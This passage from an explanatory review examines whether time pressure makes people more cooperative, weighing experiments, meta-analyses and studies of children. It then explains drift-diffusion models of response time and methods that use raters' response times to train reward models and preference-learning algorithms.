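Isler and colleagues made two main changes. First, they let people practise with the slider used to enter contributions. In the 2012 studies, players first saw the slider when they had to decide, so hurried players had to learn it under time pressure while delayed players had time to work it out. The old slider also started with its pointer in the middle, which might draw a hurried player towards giving half, so the new one started empty. Second, they told players that anyone who broke the time rule would earn nothing extra from the game.

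Compliance rose to 90.0% under time pressure and 92.7% under forced delay. Hurried players took 6.9 seconds on average and delayed players 32.9.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Some people read short instructions based on those of Study 6. Others read a long, analytical version of the kind common in economics, with formulas and worked calculations. A third group had the short text plus an on-screen calculator that showed what everyone would earn from different contributions. Isler and colleagues expected the long version to put everyone who read it in a reflective mood and weaken the effect of the deadline.

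| Instructions | Time pressure minus forced delay (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 7.44 | −0.22 to 15.10 |
| **Long and analytical** | −0.49 | −7.93 to 6.95 |
| **Short with calculator** | 4.75 | −2.81 to 12.32 |

With the short instructions, the researchers' rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.025, meaning that if hurry had no effect, a difference at least as extreme would turn up in about one in 40 experiments. Leaving out the few people who broke the time rule hardly changed the estimate, which became 7.12. Isler and colleagues described the result as the first independent evidence from time pressure that intuition favours cooperation in a social dilemma.

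This result is better evidence than any analysis of only the people who met the deadline, because selection can't explain it, but it isn't strong evidence. The interval for the short instructions just includes zero, and a reader who didn't share the researchers' expectations about the other two versions would want to count all three. The simple average of the three differences is 3.9 points, about half the headline figure. It is also compatible with the replication in 21 laboratories, which could have missed an effect of that size on people who met the deadline. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 82 experiments, still said the key results had failed to replicate in preregistered studies, where researchers fix their plans in advance.

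In this experiment, people whom Isler and colleagues told to think carefully still gave more than half of their money. Time pressure may increase giving, but most of the giving in these games remains after people reflect for half a minute.

### Misunderstanding the game

A public goods game is a social dilemma only for players who realise that contributing helps the group and costs the giver, and many don't. In Study 6 of the 2012 paper, 45.6% of players wrongly answered at least one of two questions, which asked what contribution would earn the most for the player and what contribution would earn the most for the group. In the replication, 35.9% did.

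Confusion about the rules could make time pressure appear to increase cooperation. Players who are made to wait can work out that contributing loses them money, while hurried players have to act on a first reading of the rules. If more of the hurried players then contributed by mistake, the experimenter might attribute the higher contributions to a cooperative intuition. Questions after the game might not reveal the confusion, because they normally have no time limit and a hurried player who was confused when choosing could work out the right answers later.

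Isler and colleagues therefore put time limits on the questions as well. After the game, they randomly reassigned everyone to hurry or wait, and paid 20 pence for each correct answer. Hurried and delayed people understood the game about equally well under all three sets of instructions. This is some evidence that a deadline doesn't by itself cause confusion, but it isn't conclusive because only 61.6% of hurried people answered the harder question, about their own best contribution, within the limit.

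The longer instructions increased confusion. Of the people who read them, 31.8% answered both questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the short version and 51.4% for the version with the calculator. People who misunderstood the game gave about as much as people who understood it.

Confusion could also hide a real effect, because people who think contributing is profitable have no reason to give less after thinking. In the short-instructions group, Isler and colleagues found a significant effect of time pressure only among people who understood the game. They used a regression that allows for the many players who give exactly nothing or everything, so its figures aren't ordinary differences in contributions. The effect was 28.97 (interval 1.88 to 56.06) among those who understood and 11.67 (−7.28 to 30.63) among those who didn't. The intervals overlap so much that the groups may not differ.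 In the replication's far larger sample, the 2,304 players who understood the game gave no more when hurried.

### Two answers from each person

Another way to avoid selection is to ask everyone for both a fast answer and a slow one, as Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys did in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. This two-response design shows whether a person who ends up generous started out selfish, which an experiment with separate groups can't show.

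Whether people were generous or selfish at the end, they had usually made the same choice in their first answer. Neither the self-control view nor the social heuristics hypothesis predicts this for most people, because in both, deliberation corrects an impulse. The result fits better with the idea that people have different intuitions and that reflection usually doesn't change their choices.

This design may understate how much deliberation matters to someone seeing the question for the first time, because a person who has just given an answer may repeat it to be consistent or because the question no longer seems worth the effort. Using separate groups avoids that problem, but players who answer late can distort the comparison. It is therefore reassuring that both designs produce the same finding, that extra time changes most people's choices little.

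### Children

Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, tested time limits on 537 Italian children aged 3 to 10. Each child had to either answer within ten seconds or wait at least ten seconds before answering. About 95% of the hurried children met the limit, and the researchers kept the rest in the analysis, so the results aren't biased by excluding slow children.

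The children played with candies. In the public goods game, each child had four and could put none, two or all four into a common bowl. The children also decided how many to give a partner, whether to accept a partner's offer in an ultimatum game, and whether to lie about which group they belonged to in order to get more. The other players were imaginary, though the children believed they were real. The researchers combined all these choices into a single prosociality score, which was higher for children who contributed, gave, told the truth and accepted low offers.

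At age 3, hurried children scored clearly higher on prosociality than children who had to wait. The gap shrank with each year of age because older children were more prosocial when they had to wait, while hurried children scored about the same at every age. At 9 and 10 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

When they had time to think, the older children made more generous choices than the younger ones, which isn't the pattern adults would show if deliberation simply uncovered the selfish answer. Margoni and colleagues point to earlier theories of moral development, in which children need years before they can reflect on moral rules and apply them. They also cite an earlier experiment in which hurry made adolescents more selfish in a public goods game. Whether hurry makes people more or less generous may therefore depend on age, although nobody has followed the same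 children as they grow up.

The results were weaker for cooperation alone than for the combined score. In the public goods game, hurried 3-year-olds contributed more, but the interval for the difference just included zero, and there was no clear difference by age 6. The largest effect was on honesty. The researchers did not preregister the study, and because every group had a time rule, they couldn't tell whether hurrying made the youngest children more generous or waiting made them less so.

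Other experiments on children have had mixed results. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* cites one in which children aged 3 to 7 shared more stickers under time pressure than after a delay. Margoni and colleagues cite another in which time pressure made children help less. Sharing stickers and helping someone place different demands on a child, so time pressure may not affect both in the same way.

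### What hurried people have time to look at

In the experiments so far, all participants learned the rules before timing began. In many real decisions, people also have to find out what is at stake, and hurrying leaves them less time to do so.

A preregistered study of dictator and ultimatum games, *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, measured how much information people looked at before each choice. Its time limits were far shorter than ten seconds, and people answered in about 1.1 seconds under high time pressure and 2.2 seconds under low time pressure. In the dictator game, hurried people looked at information an average of 1.39 times per choice, and people with more time looked 2.17 times. In the ultimatum game, the averages were 1.66 and 2.21. Hurried people were also less likely to look at both pieces of information.

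Fast and slow choices in such a game may differ because people knew different things when they chose, not because they weighed the information differently. In that case, the difference would not be evidence about intuitive generosity or selfishness. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same information before the time limit starts, or by recording what each person looked at and comparing only people who saw the same things.

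## What the meta-analyses find when the experiments are pooled

Most experiments on time limits are too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, usually giving more weight to those that measured the effect more precisely. This reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct a flaw that the experiments share. Depending on which experiments and participants they counted, meta-analysts have estimated that promoting intuition raises cooperation by anywhere from one to six percentage points.

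### Cooperation that can pay and cooperation that can't

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Fifty-one tested pure cooperation, which never benefits the person who cooperates, and 16 tested strategic cooperation, which can benefit them.

The trust game contains both pure and strategic cooperation. Suppose the first player has $10 and can send any of it to the second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If they are strangers who will play only once, returning money is a pure loss for the second player. But the first player can gain by sending money. A first player who sends all $10 ends up with $15 if the second player returns half of the $30, and with nothing if the second player keeps it all. As Capraro explains, Rand also counted offers in the ultimatum game as strategic, because a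 generous offer pays if the other player would have rejected a smaller one.

Rand found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition over deliberation in 51 studies of pure cooperation, but no significant difference in 16 studies of strategic cooperation. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, 16 studies can easily miss an effect that 51 would detect, so the result for strategic cooperation is weaker evidence than the result for pure cooperation.

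The 17.3% is a relative increase. Judging by comparisons in Kvarven and colleagues, the absolute gap was about 6.1 percentage points, which would fit a rise from about 35% to 41%. Rand's main analysis excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions. With everyone included, the gap was about 4.2 points, so nearly a third of the effect depended on those exclusions.

Rand also looked for publication bias, which arises when disappointing results stay unpublished. Egger's test and Begg's test check whether small experiments report larger effects than big ones, which would happen if researchers published small experiments only when the results were striking. A p-curve shows the distribution of statistically significant p-values. A real effect produces many p-values far below the usual cut-off of 0.05, while selective reporting of a nonexistent effect tends to produce p-values just under it.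 None of the three methods showed signs of publication bias.

These checks can't detect the selection problem in the time-pressure experiments. Leaving out late players can create a gap between the conditions in both small and large experiments, so the gap can pass all three checks even if hurrying people has no effect.

### Counting everyone

Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and counted everyone, including those who broke the time rule. They accepted only experiments with real money and no deception, in which people played a public goods game or prisoner's dilemma once and chose simultaneously. Their data included 44 of Rand's 51 experiments on pure cooperation and all 21 laboratories from the Registered Replication Report. They also kept experiments whose instructions mentioned the time limit, which Rand had excluded because the warning might interfere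 with people's understanding of the game.

Kvarven and colleagues justified counting everyone, including people who disobeyed the time rule, by reanalysing data from a 2014 paper by Rand and co-authors. They found that people who obeyed the rule differed from those who didn't. For example, participants in India were about 25 percentage points less likely to obey than Americans, and they also cooperated somewhat less.

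The overall effect was 2.19 percentage points, about half of Rand's estimate with all participants included. Rand responded to an early version of the paper with an update, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019). It pooled 91 experiments on pure cooperation, also included all participants, and found an effect of 3.1 points. Both teams then repeated the analysis without experiments that had told people to rely on emotion.

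| Meta-analysis | Experiments on pure cooperation | People who broke the rules | Effect of promoting intuition (percentage points) | Effect without emotion instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, main analysis | 51 | Left out | 6.1 | – |
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, everyone counted | 51 | Included | 4.2 | – |
| Rand, 2019 update | 91 | Included | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | 82 | Included | 2.2 | 1.0 |

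Rand concluded that the evidence supports the social heuristics hypothesis, while Kvarven and colleagues concluded that there is no compelling evidence for it. Yet their estimates in the last column are close. Rand's estimate of 1.6 points has a p-value of 0.009, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.8. Kvarven and colleagues' estimate has a p-value of 0.076, which implies an interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.1. The teams disagree about whether the effect is zero, but both sets of results suggest it is small.

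Rand argued that Kvarven and colleagues missed the effect because they excluded games in which players move one after the other. When Kvarven's team added those games back in several combinations, the effect never exceeded 1.8 points or reached statistical significance.

Kvarven and colleagues addressed publication bias by analysing preregistered experiments separately, since preregistration leaves researchers less room to choose an analysis that favours their hypothesis. In those experiments, the effect was 0.79 points and not statistically significant. They suggest that early published results may have overstated the effect, and that the average shrank as replications accumulated.

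### The six experiments on emotion

Six of the 82 experiments told people to rely on emotion rather than reason when deciding how to divide the money. Kvarven and colleagues' separate estimates for each method show that these six differed clearly from the rest.

| Method of promoting intuition | Estimated effect on cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Telling people to rely on emotion** | 15.5 |
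| **Other instructions, such as to use intuition** | 3.2 |
| **Recalling a time when intuition paid off** | 1.8 |
| **Mental load** | 1.3 |
| **Time pressure** | 0.6 |
| **Depletion** | 0.4 |

Only the emotion instructions differed significantly from time pressure. A rough calculation shows how much they contribute to the overall result. If 76 experiments have an average effect of 1.0 point, six have an average of 15.5, and each experiment counts equally, the overall average is

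(76 × 1.0 + 6 × 15.5) / 82 = 2.1 points.

That is close to the published 2.19, although the published analysis weighted experiments by their precision. Six experiments account for more than half of the total.

Much of the variation between studies also comes from pooling the emotion experiments with the others. Even if every experiment measured the same true effect, the results would differ because each tests different people, so meta-analysts estimate how much of the variation goes beyond chance. Across the 82 experiments, effects ranged from −9 to 32 points, and Kvarven and colleagues attributed 62% of the variation to real differences between experiments. They estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. Without the emotion experiments, the 62% fell to 20% and the standard deviation fell to about 2.1 points.

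Kvarven and colleagues suspect that people took the emotion instructions as a hint. An instruction to use your heart can sound like a request to be nice, and one to use your brain like a warning not to be gullible. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants do what they think the experimenter wants. A deadline reveals less about what the experimenter wants, because someone with ten seconds to decide may guess that the experiment is about speed, but not whether hurried people are expected to give more or less.

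The other possibility is that emotion instructions work because they are the only method that changes how people think. This is plausible because many people miss deadlines, but almost anyone can follow an instruction to rely on emotion. In Isler and Yilmaz's comparison of methods, that instruction also lowered scores on questions with tempting wrong answers more than any other method did. A wish to be nice can't explain the lower scores, because the questions were about things like the price of a ball.

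But the same comparison makes it hard to explain the size of the difference. Emotion instructions lowered scores only about a third more than a ten-second limit did, yet their estimated effect on cooperation is 25 times as large. Missed deadlines account for some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Kvarven and colleagues add that the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason to expect emotion instructions to work when other methods didn't.

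Both explanations could be partly right. Emotion may also do more than replace deliberation, since sympathy for the other players is itself a reason to give. An experimenter could test the demand effect by asking people what they think the instruction is meant to make them do, or by evoking feelings without mentioning emotion or reason. In his 2019 review, Capraro knew of no experiment on these social decisions that had used such subtle prompts. Until someone separates the explanations, the 15.5 points can't be used to estimate how much intuition increases cooperation.

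### Altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgement

Someone contributing to a public goods game may consider what the others will give. In a dictator game only one person decides, so giving is a cleaner measure of altruism, the willingness to give something up to benefit someone else. Reciprocity is a response to what another person has done, and it is positive when someone pays to reward that person and negative when someone pays to punish them, for example by rejecting a low offer in an ultimatum game.

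Capraro covered all of these in the 2024 meta-analysis, along with truth-telling and moral dilemmas. Margoni and colleagues, including Capraro, summarise its results and those of related meta-analyses. They report that promoting intuition generally increases cooperation, but the other results don't show that intuition generally makes people kinder.

| Decision | What promoting intuition does |
|---|---|
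| **Giving in a dictator game** | No reliable effect |
| **Trusting someone with money, or returning it** | No reliable effect |
| **Making an ultimatum offer** | Larger offers |
| **Responding to a low ultimatum offer** | More rejections |
| **Lying when no particular person is harmed** | More lying |
| **Lying when a particular person is harmed** | No increase in lying |
| **Lying when it takes effort to work out which lie pays** | More honesty |
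| **Directly harming one person to save several** | More refusals |
| **Harming one person as a side effect of saving several** | No reliable effect |

In one of the two moral dilemmas, pushing someone off a bridge uses that person's body to stop a runaway trolley and save others. In the other, diverting the trolley harms someone standing on the other track as a side effect. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes the evidence on direct harm as converging and the evidence on generosity as mixed.

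The results on honesty show why task details matter. If an experimenter pays people according to their report of a die roll that only they can see, the profitable lie is obvious and no particular person loses by it. If people have to work out which false answer pays best, telling the truth takes less thought than lying. Hurry could therefore increase lying in the first task and honesty in the second without changing how much anyone values the truth.

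Meta-analyses also disagree about altruism. Kvarven and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand and co-authors, which found that promoting intuition made women, but not men, more generous in dictator games. A later meta-analysis by Fromell and co-authors found that it had no effect on women and made men less generous. Both found a sex difference in the same direction, but only the first found that intuition made either sex more generous.

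Capraro explains the wider pattern by proposing that intuition favours self-preservation. A proposer who makes a larger ultimatum offer is less likely to end up with nothing. A responder who rejects a low offer avoids ending up with less than the proposer. Someone who refuses to push a person off a bridge avoids causing direct harm, which in ordinary life might provoke retaliation. A cautious person has little reason to be honest when there is no particular victim to retaliate, and little reason to give in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot hurt the giver.

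This account fits more of the results than a general instinct to cooperate does. But Capraro developed it to organise results that researchers already had, and the 2019 version of the review contained a different theory, based on equilibria in everyday games. A better test would be to predict the outcome of a new kind of decision. The account also doesn't cover what deliberation favours, so we can't use it to predict whether people who reflect will become more generous or less.

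Ultimatum offers also complicate Rand's distinction between pure and strategic cooperation. Rand counted these offers as strategic and found that intuition had no significant effect on strategic cooperation overall, but Capraro's later analysis found that intuition increases ultimatum offers. Perhaps Rand had too few studies to detect the effect, or perhaps intuition affects ultimatum offers and trust decisions differently and Rand's average hid the difference.

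### What a deadline alone is likely to change

Kvarven and colleagues estimate that time pressure alone raises cooperation by 0.6 percentage points, which is the most relevant figure for someone collecting data under a time limit. The standard error gives a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 2.1 points. If 500 out of 1,000 people would cooperate after a delay, about 506 would cooperate under a deadline, with a plausible range of 491 to 521.

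This estimate includes people who missed the deadline, so it understates the effect of deciding quickly. In the experiments with time limits, about 76% of participants followed their instructions on average. If the hurried and delayed groups were the same size, the instructions changed whether about 53% of people decided before or after the limit. Dividing by 0.53 raises the estimate to 1.2 points and the top of the interval to about 4. Isler and colleagues' experiment, in which nearly everyone complied, had an average difference of 3.9 points across its three sets of instructions, at the top of that range.

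Rand expects larger effects from experiments in which more people comply and understand the game. Kvarven and colleagues found no significant relationship between an experiment's compliance rate and its effect, although their data can't rule out a difference of several points. A deadline will probably raise cooperation by zero to two points in ordinary use, and perhaps by as much as four if everyone meets it. Individual projects may fall outside that range, since the true effect seems to vary somewhat between settings even without emotion instructions.

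A small average effect could hide opposite reactions in different people, and the results would still look consistent across laboratories if each tested a similar mix of people. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, found a hint of this among 652 people who divided 96 points between themselves and three others. Slower choices were modestly less generous among people who habitually take other people's viewpoints and more generous among those who rarely do, though the second result was not statistically significant. The researchers measured decision times without imposing them, so the result doesn't show how either group would react to a deadline. Kvarven and colleagues also cite a study of time pressure in dictator games that found little evidence of such differences across many personal characteristics.

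Few data collectors could measure an average effect this small. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and 15,486 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.8 points. Even the replication in 21 laboratories had less than a quarter of the participants needed to detect the larger difference.

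The effect would also hardly change a reward model. None of these experiments tested comparisons between chatbot answers, but suppose the shift were the same. If unhurried raters split evenly between two answers and a deadline moved the split to 50.6%, the model's fitted scores for them would differ by 0.02. A four-point shift would make the difference 0.16, and an instruction to rely on emotion that moved the split by 15.5 points would make it 0.64. A collector who wants fast answers therefore has more reason to worry about the wording of the request than about the deadline.

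## What response times reveal, and their use in reward models

A developer can learn from people's speed without setting a deadline, because software can record how long each person takes to choose. Several research groups have proposed training reward models on these response times. They take a quick choice as a sign that the person found it easy, without assuming that it was intuitive.

### Easy choices are fast

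In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015), Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues argue that people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. A difference in speed may therefore reflect the strength of a preference rather than the kind of thinking behind it.

They tested this with a dictator game in which 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish split and a generous one. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous choices about 3.1. This difference may not mean that selfishness is intuitive, because people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more selfish someone was, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones. The researchers then estimated how much each person valued the other player's money, and used this to calculate how much better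 one option was than the other for that person. When the difference in value was equally large, selfish and generous choices took the same time.

Krajbich and colleagues also repeated the public goods game from the 2012 paper at three rates of return. Each unit contributed paid every group member, including the contributor, 0.3, 0.5 (the original rate) or 0.9 units. Contributors lost money at every rate, from 0.7 units per unit given at the lowest to 0.1 at the highest. The 175 players who understood the game decided once at each rate.

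| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of players | Slower half of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| **0.5** | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| **0.9** | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave more only when giving was cheap. At the original rate they gave less, though that difference was not statistically significant. If quick choices came from a cooperative intuition, the faster half should have given more at every rate. A researcher can therefore make generosity look fast or slow by changing how much it costs to give. Krajbich and colleagues point out that this result doesn't count against experiments that impose deadlines.

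Rand came to a similar view of recorded times. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reported seven studies of decision conflict, the feeling of being torn between options. People who gave an intermediate amount took longer than people who were extremely selfish or generous. Making people more conflicted slowed their decisions and led them to choose more intermediate amounts. Encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation, but it didn't make choices more extreme or people less conflicted.

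Whether quick deciders are generous on average then depends on which extreme is more common. In *Cooperation and decision time*, Evans and Rand (2018) say that cooperation between strangers is less common in India than in the United States, and they cite a study in which people from the United States chose cooperation faster than people from India.

Individuals differ in the same way. Social value orientation is a measure of how much weight someone gives to other people's payoffs. Researchers calculate it from a series of choices about dividing points with another person, and express it as an angle from about −16 to 61 degrees, with higher values for more prosocial people. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, pooled eight studies in which 5,232 people played public goods games or prisoner's dilemmas without a time limit.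 In their main model, when the logarithm of response time is higher by one, cooperation differs by

14.95 − 0.83 × (social value orientation)

percentage points. That is about 15 points more cooperation for people at 0 degrees, no difference at 18 degrees and 18 points less at 40 degrees. Among selfish people, in other words, the slow ones cooperate more than the fast ones, and among prosocial people they cooperate less.

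Andrighetto and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show that a generous person becomes more selfish by thinking for longer. The slow prosocial players were different people from the fast ones, and probably more conflicted.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model precisely links the speed of a choice to strength of preference. In the model, a person deciding whether to give or keep some money accumulates evidence for the two options in a running total, which starts at zero and fluctuates at random. The person gives if the total reaches +b and keeps the money if it reaches −b.

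The total also drifts at an average rate v, which represents how much more the person values giving than keeping. If v is negative, they lean towards keeping. The boundary b represents caution, since someone with a high b needs more evidence before choosing. The model predicts that

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(bv).

Here tanh(bv) equals the probability of giving minus the probability of keeping. If v is zero, the mean decision time is b². Recorded response times are longer than decision times because they include non-decision time, which people spend reading the options and pressing a key.

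The further v is from zero, the faster the person decides. With b = 1, the mean decision time is 1 when v is 0, 0.76 when v is ±1, and 0.33 when v is ±3. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2bv, so a reward model trained only on choices can't separate the strength of a preference from the chooser's caution.

Researchers usually represent time pressure as a lower b, because hurried people have to decide on less evidence. Suppose a deadline halves b and leaves v unchanged.

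| | Unhurried (b = 1) | Hurried (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leans towards keeping (v = −1)** | Gives 12% of the time | Gives 27% of the time |
| **Leans towards giving (v = 1)** | Gives 88% of the time | Gives 73% of the time |
| **Mean decision time for either person** | 0.76 | 0.23 |

The person who leans towards keeping gives more than twice as often when hurried because their choices are noisier, not because they value giving more or have a generous intuition. A reward model trained on their choices would score keeping 2 points above giving if they chose without the deadline, but only 1 point above if they chose with it, as if their preference had become half as strong.

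Noise can also change a group's average giving. If 70% of people lean towards keeping and 30% towards giving, the deadline raises average giving from 35% to 41%. With the proportions reversed, giving falls from 65% to 59%, and in an evenly split group it stays at 50%. The six-point rise is about as large as the highest estimate in the meta-analyses of intuition and cooperation.

But noise of this kind only pushes choices towards an even split. It could have contributed to the difference in Study 7 of the 2012 paper, where both groups gave less than half of their money on average. It is a poor explanation for the increase that Isler and colleagues found with short instructions, because their delayed players already gave more than half.

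In the model, a person's fast and slow choices contain the same share of giving as long as their v and b stay the same. Someone who gives 12% of the time gives in 12% of their fast choices and 12% of their slow ones. Speed and generosity become correlated when researchers combine data from people or games with different values of v, as in the three versions of the public goods game.

### How an intuitive default would appear

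An intuitive habit of giving would do more than add noise. In the model, it appears as a starting point closer to the boundary for giving, so that the person needs less evidence to give than to keep. If the total starts at s instead of zero, the probability of giving is

(1 − exp(−2v(b + s))) / (1 − exp(−4bv)).

A shift of 0.4 covers 40% of the distance to the boundary when b = 1 and 80% when b = 0.5, so the habit has more influence on a hurried person.

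| Person | Gives when unhurried (b = 1) | Gives when hurried (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leans towards keeping, no habit** | 12% | 27% |
| **Leans towards keeping, habit of giving** | 29% | 79% |
| **Leans towards keeping, habit of keeping** | 4% | 3% |
| **Leans towards giving, no habit** | 88% | 73% |
| **Leans towards giving, habit of giving** | 96% | 97% |

Someone who leans towards keeping the money but has a habit of giving behaves as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. They usually give when hurried and usually keep it when they have more time. A lower b can't produce that reversal by itself, because without a shifted starting point, people always choose the option they value more over half the time.

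Chen and Krajbich looked for shifted starting points in 102 people who each made 200 choices in small dictator games. In one game, a person could take 95 and leave the other player 18, or take 85 and leave 21. People had two seconds per choice in one block of 50 games, had to wait ten seconds before choosing in another, and had no time constraint in the remaining 100. Time pressure amplified people's usual leanings, whereas a lower decision threshold b alone would have pulled everyone's choices towards 50%.

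The researchers then estimated each person's starting point from the games without a time rule, on a scale from 0 at the generous boundary to 1 at the selfish boundary. The average was 0.45 for the 46 people who were more generous under pressure than after a delay, and 0.56 for the 56 who were more selfish. The starting points came from different choices than the ones used to group people, so this comparison tests the explanation on separate data. The model with an adjustable starting point also fitted 71 of the 102 people better than one with a neutral starting point.

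People under time pressure still weighed the payoffs. Even with a two-second limit, they decided faster when one option was much better for them, as expected if people decide through a single process of accumulating evidence. If their responses had been purely automatic, their speed would have had little or no relationship to the difference in payoffs.

Chen and Krajbich studied only dictator games. In a public goods game, v would also depend on what someone expects the others to contribute. Adding response times to an ordinary statistical model of choices raised a measure of predictive power only from 0.1648 to 0.1650. The drift-diffusion model with adjustable starting points reached 0.198, so the gain came from how that model used the times.

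Hurry might also change v by changing what people pay attention to. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment in which time pressure made people less biased towards immediate payments, apparently because they focused more on the size of the payments than on their timing. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* also attributes the effects of hurry to attention. In its first study, people chose generously 36.5% of the time under high time pressure and 41.1% under low pressure, but the difference did not appear in either of two replications. If a deadline changes attention, a developer can't recover unhurried preferences by correcting only for a lower b.

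### Estimating the strength of a preference

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds response times to algorithms that learn what people like by asking them to choose. Its example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look identical in the data, but customers reject a product they dislike faster than one they almost bought.

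The table shows what choices and times reveal about preferences of different strengths when b = 1.

| Strength of preference (v) | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 55.0% | 0.997 |
| **0.2** | 59.9% | 0.987 |
| **2** | 98.2% | 0.482 |
| **3** | 99.8% | 0.332 |

Choices distinguish the two weak preferences well, but response times are almost the same. For the two strong preferences, choices are almost the same, but response time falls by nearly a third. Response times are therefore most useful when people nearly always pick the same option.

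Li and colleagues combine the two using a simple relationship. Score each choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Then

average choice / average decision time = v/b.

For a preference of strength 2, the average choice is 0.964 and the average response time is 0.482. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2, the strength of the preference. The method calculates this ratio for each pair of options, then uses linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options.

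In simulations based on three datasets of real human decisions, the algorithm had a fixed amount of a person's time to ask questions and then had to name that person's favourite option. It made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. The method assumes that value is a weighted sum of known features, that b doesn't change, and that each person's non-decision time is constant. It also needs enough repetitions of a question to calculate an average.

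A chatbot developer may show each pair of answers to only one rater, which leaves no repeated responses to average. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a separate model to predict the average response time for each pair. They can then use a neural network as the reward model, and they don't need to control which questions people receive.

An error in the predicted time would normally carry over into the reward. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and the predicted time is 10% too high. A reward model that simply divides by the predicted time would estimate the difference at 0.91. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with a rough reward model and use it to correct for the gap between predicted and actual times. For a choice Y, a response time T, a predicted time t and a rough reward difference r₀, they choose the final difference r to minimise the average of

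(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)².

With this correction, the error in the final estimate is roughly the error in the predicted time multiplied by the error in the rough reward, so two moderate errors produce a small one. If r₀ is 0.8 in the example, the final estimate is 0.98.

Sawarni and colleagues also proved that the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. They tested their method on simulated data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons between AI-generated images. The Pick-a-Pic test used real images and text prompts, but the researchers generated the choices and response times from a drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the true preferences. The method therefore works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but the test can't show whether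 they do. The method also assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, apart from any differences that the features describe.

### Raters who differ

Raters work at different speeds. If one usually takes 5 seconds and another usually takes 20, a 10-second choice suggests a weak preference from the first and a strong one from the second. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups where speed should mean the same thing, such as one rater's choices. It uses only the order of the times from fastest to slowest, not their exact lengths.

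Suppose a rater picks A over B in 2 seconds and C over D in 6 seconds. The method ranks the first comparison above the second, and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. The dummy teaches the reward model to score each chosen answer above the rejected one. If the model currently puts A ahead of B by 2 points and C ahead of D by 1 point, the probability it gives to this ranking is

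e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

If it instead puts A ahead by 1 point and C ahead by 2, the probability is only 0.22. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed ranking more probable, so the quicker choice ends up with the larger score difference. If the model were trained on the two choices alone, both sets of scores would fit the data equally well.

In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model with only 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed that the improvement came from the information in the response times by shuffling them. They also tested the method on language data, using agreement between annotators instead of response times. ResponseRank's main assumption is only that one person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, which is weaker than what the other methods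 assume.

Ranking within raters requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average strength of preference across people who disagree, even when raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

Choices alone can get that average badly wrong. Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer answer A, with v = 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer B, with v = −3. The average is

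0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2,

which favours B. But if b = 1 for everyone, about 59% of the choices go to A, so a model trained on choices favours A. More data would not help. Response times do, because people who strongly prefer B decide in about a third of the time that the others take.

Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight that depends on its response time, then average the weighted choices. With b = 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, one made in 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one made in 1 unit has a weight of 0.16. They prove that this average approaches the true average preference as the data grow. Very fast responses become rarer as the boundaries move apart, and they show how to use this to estimate b from the fastest responses.

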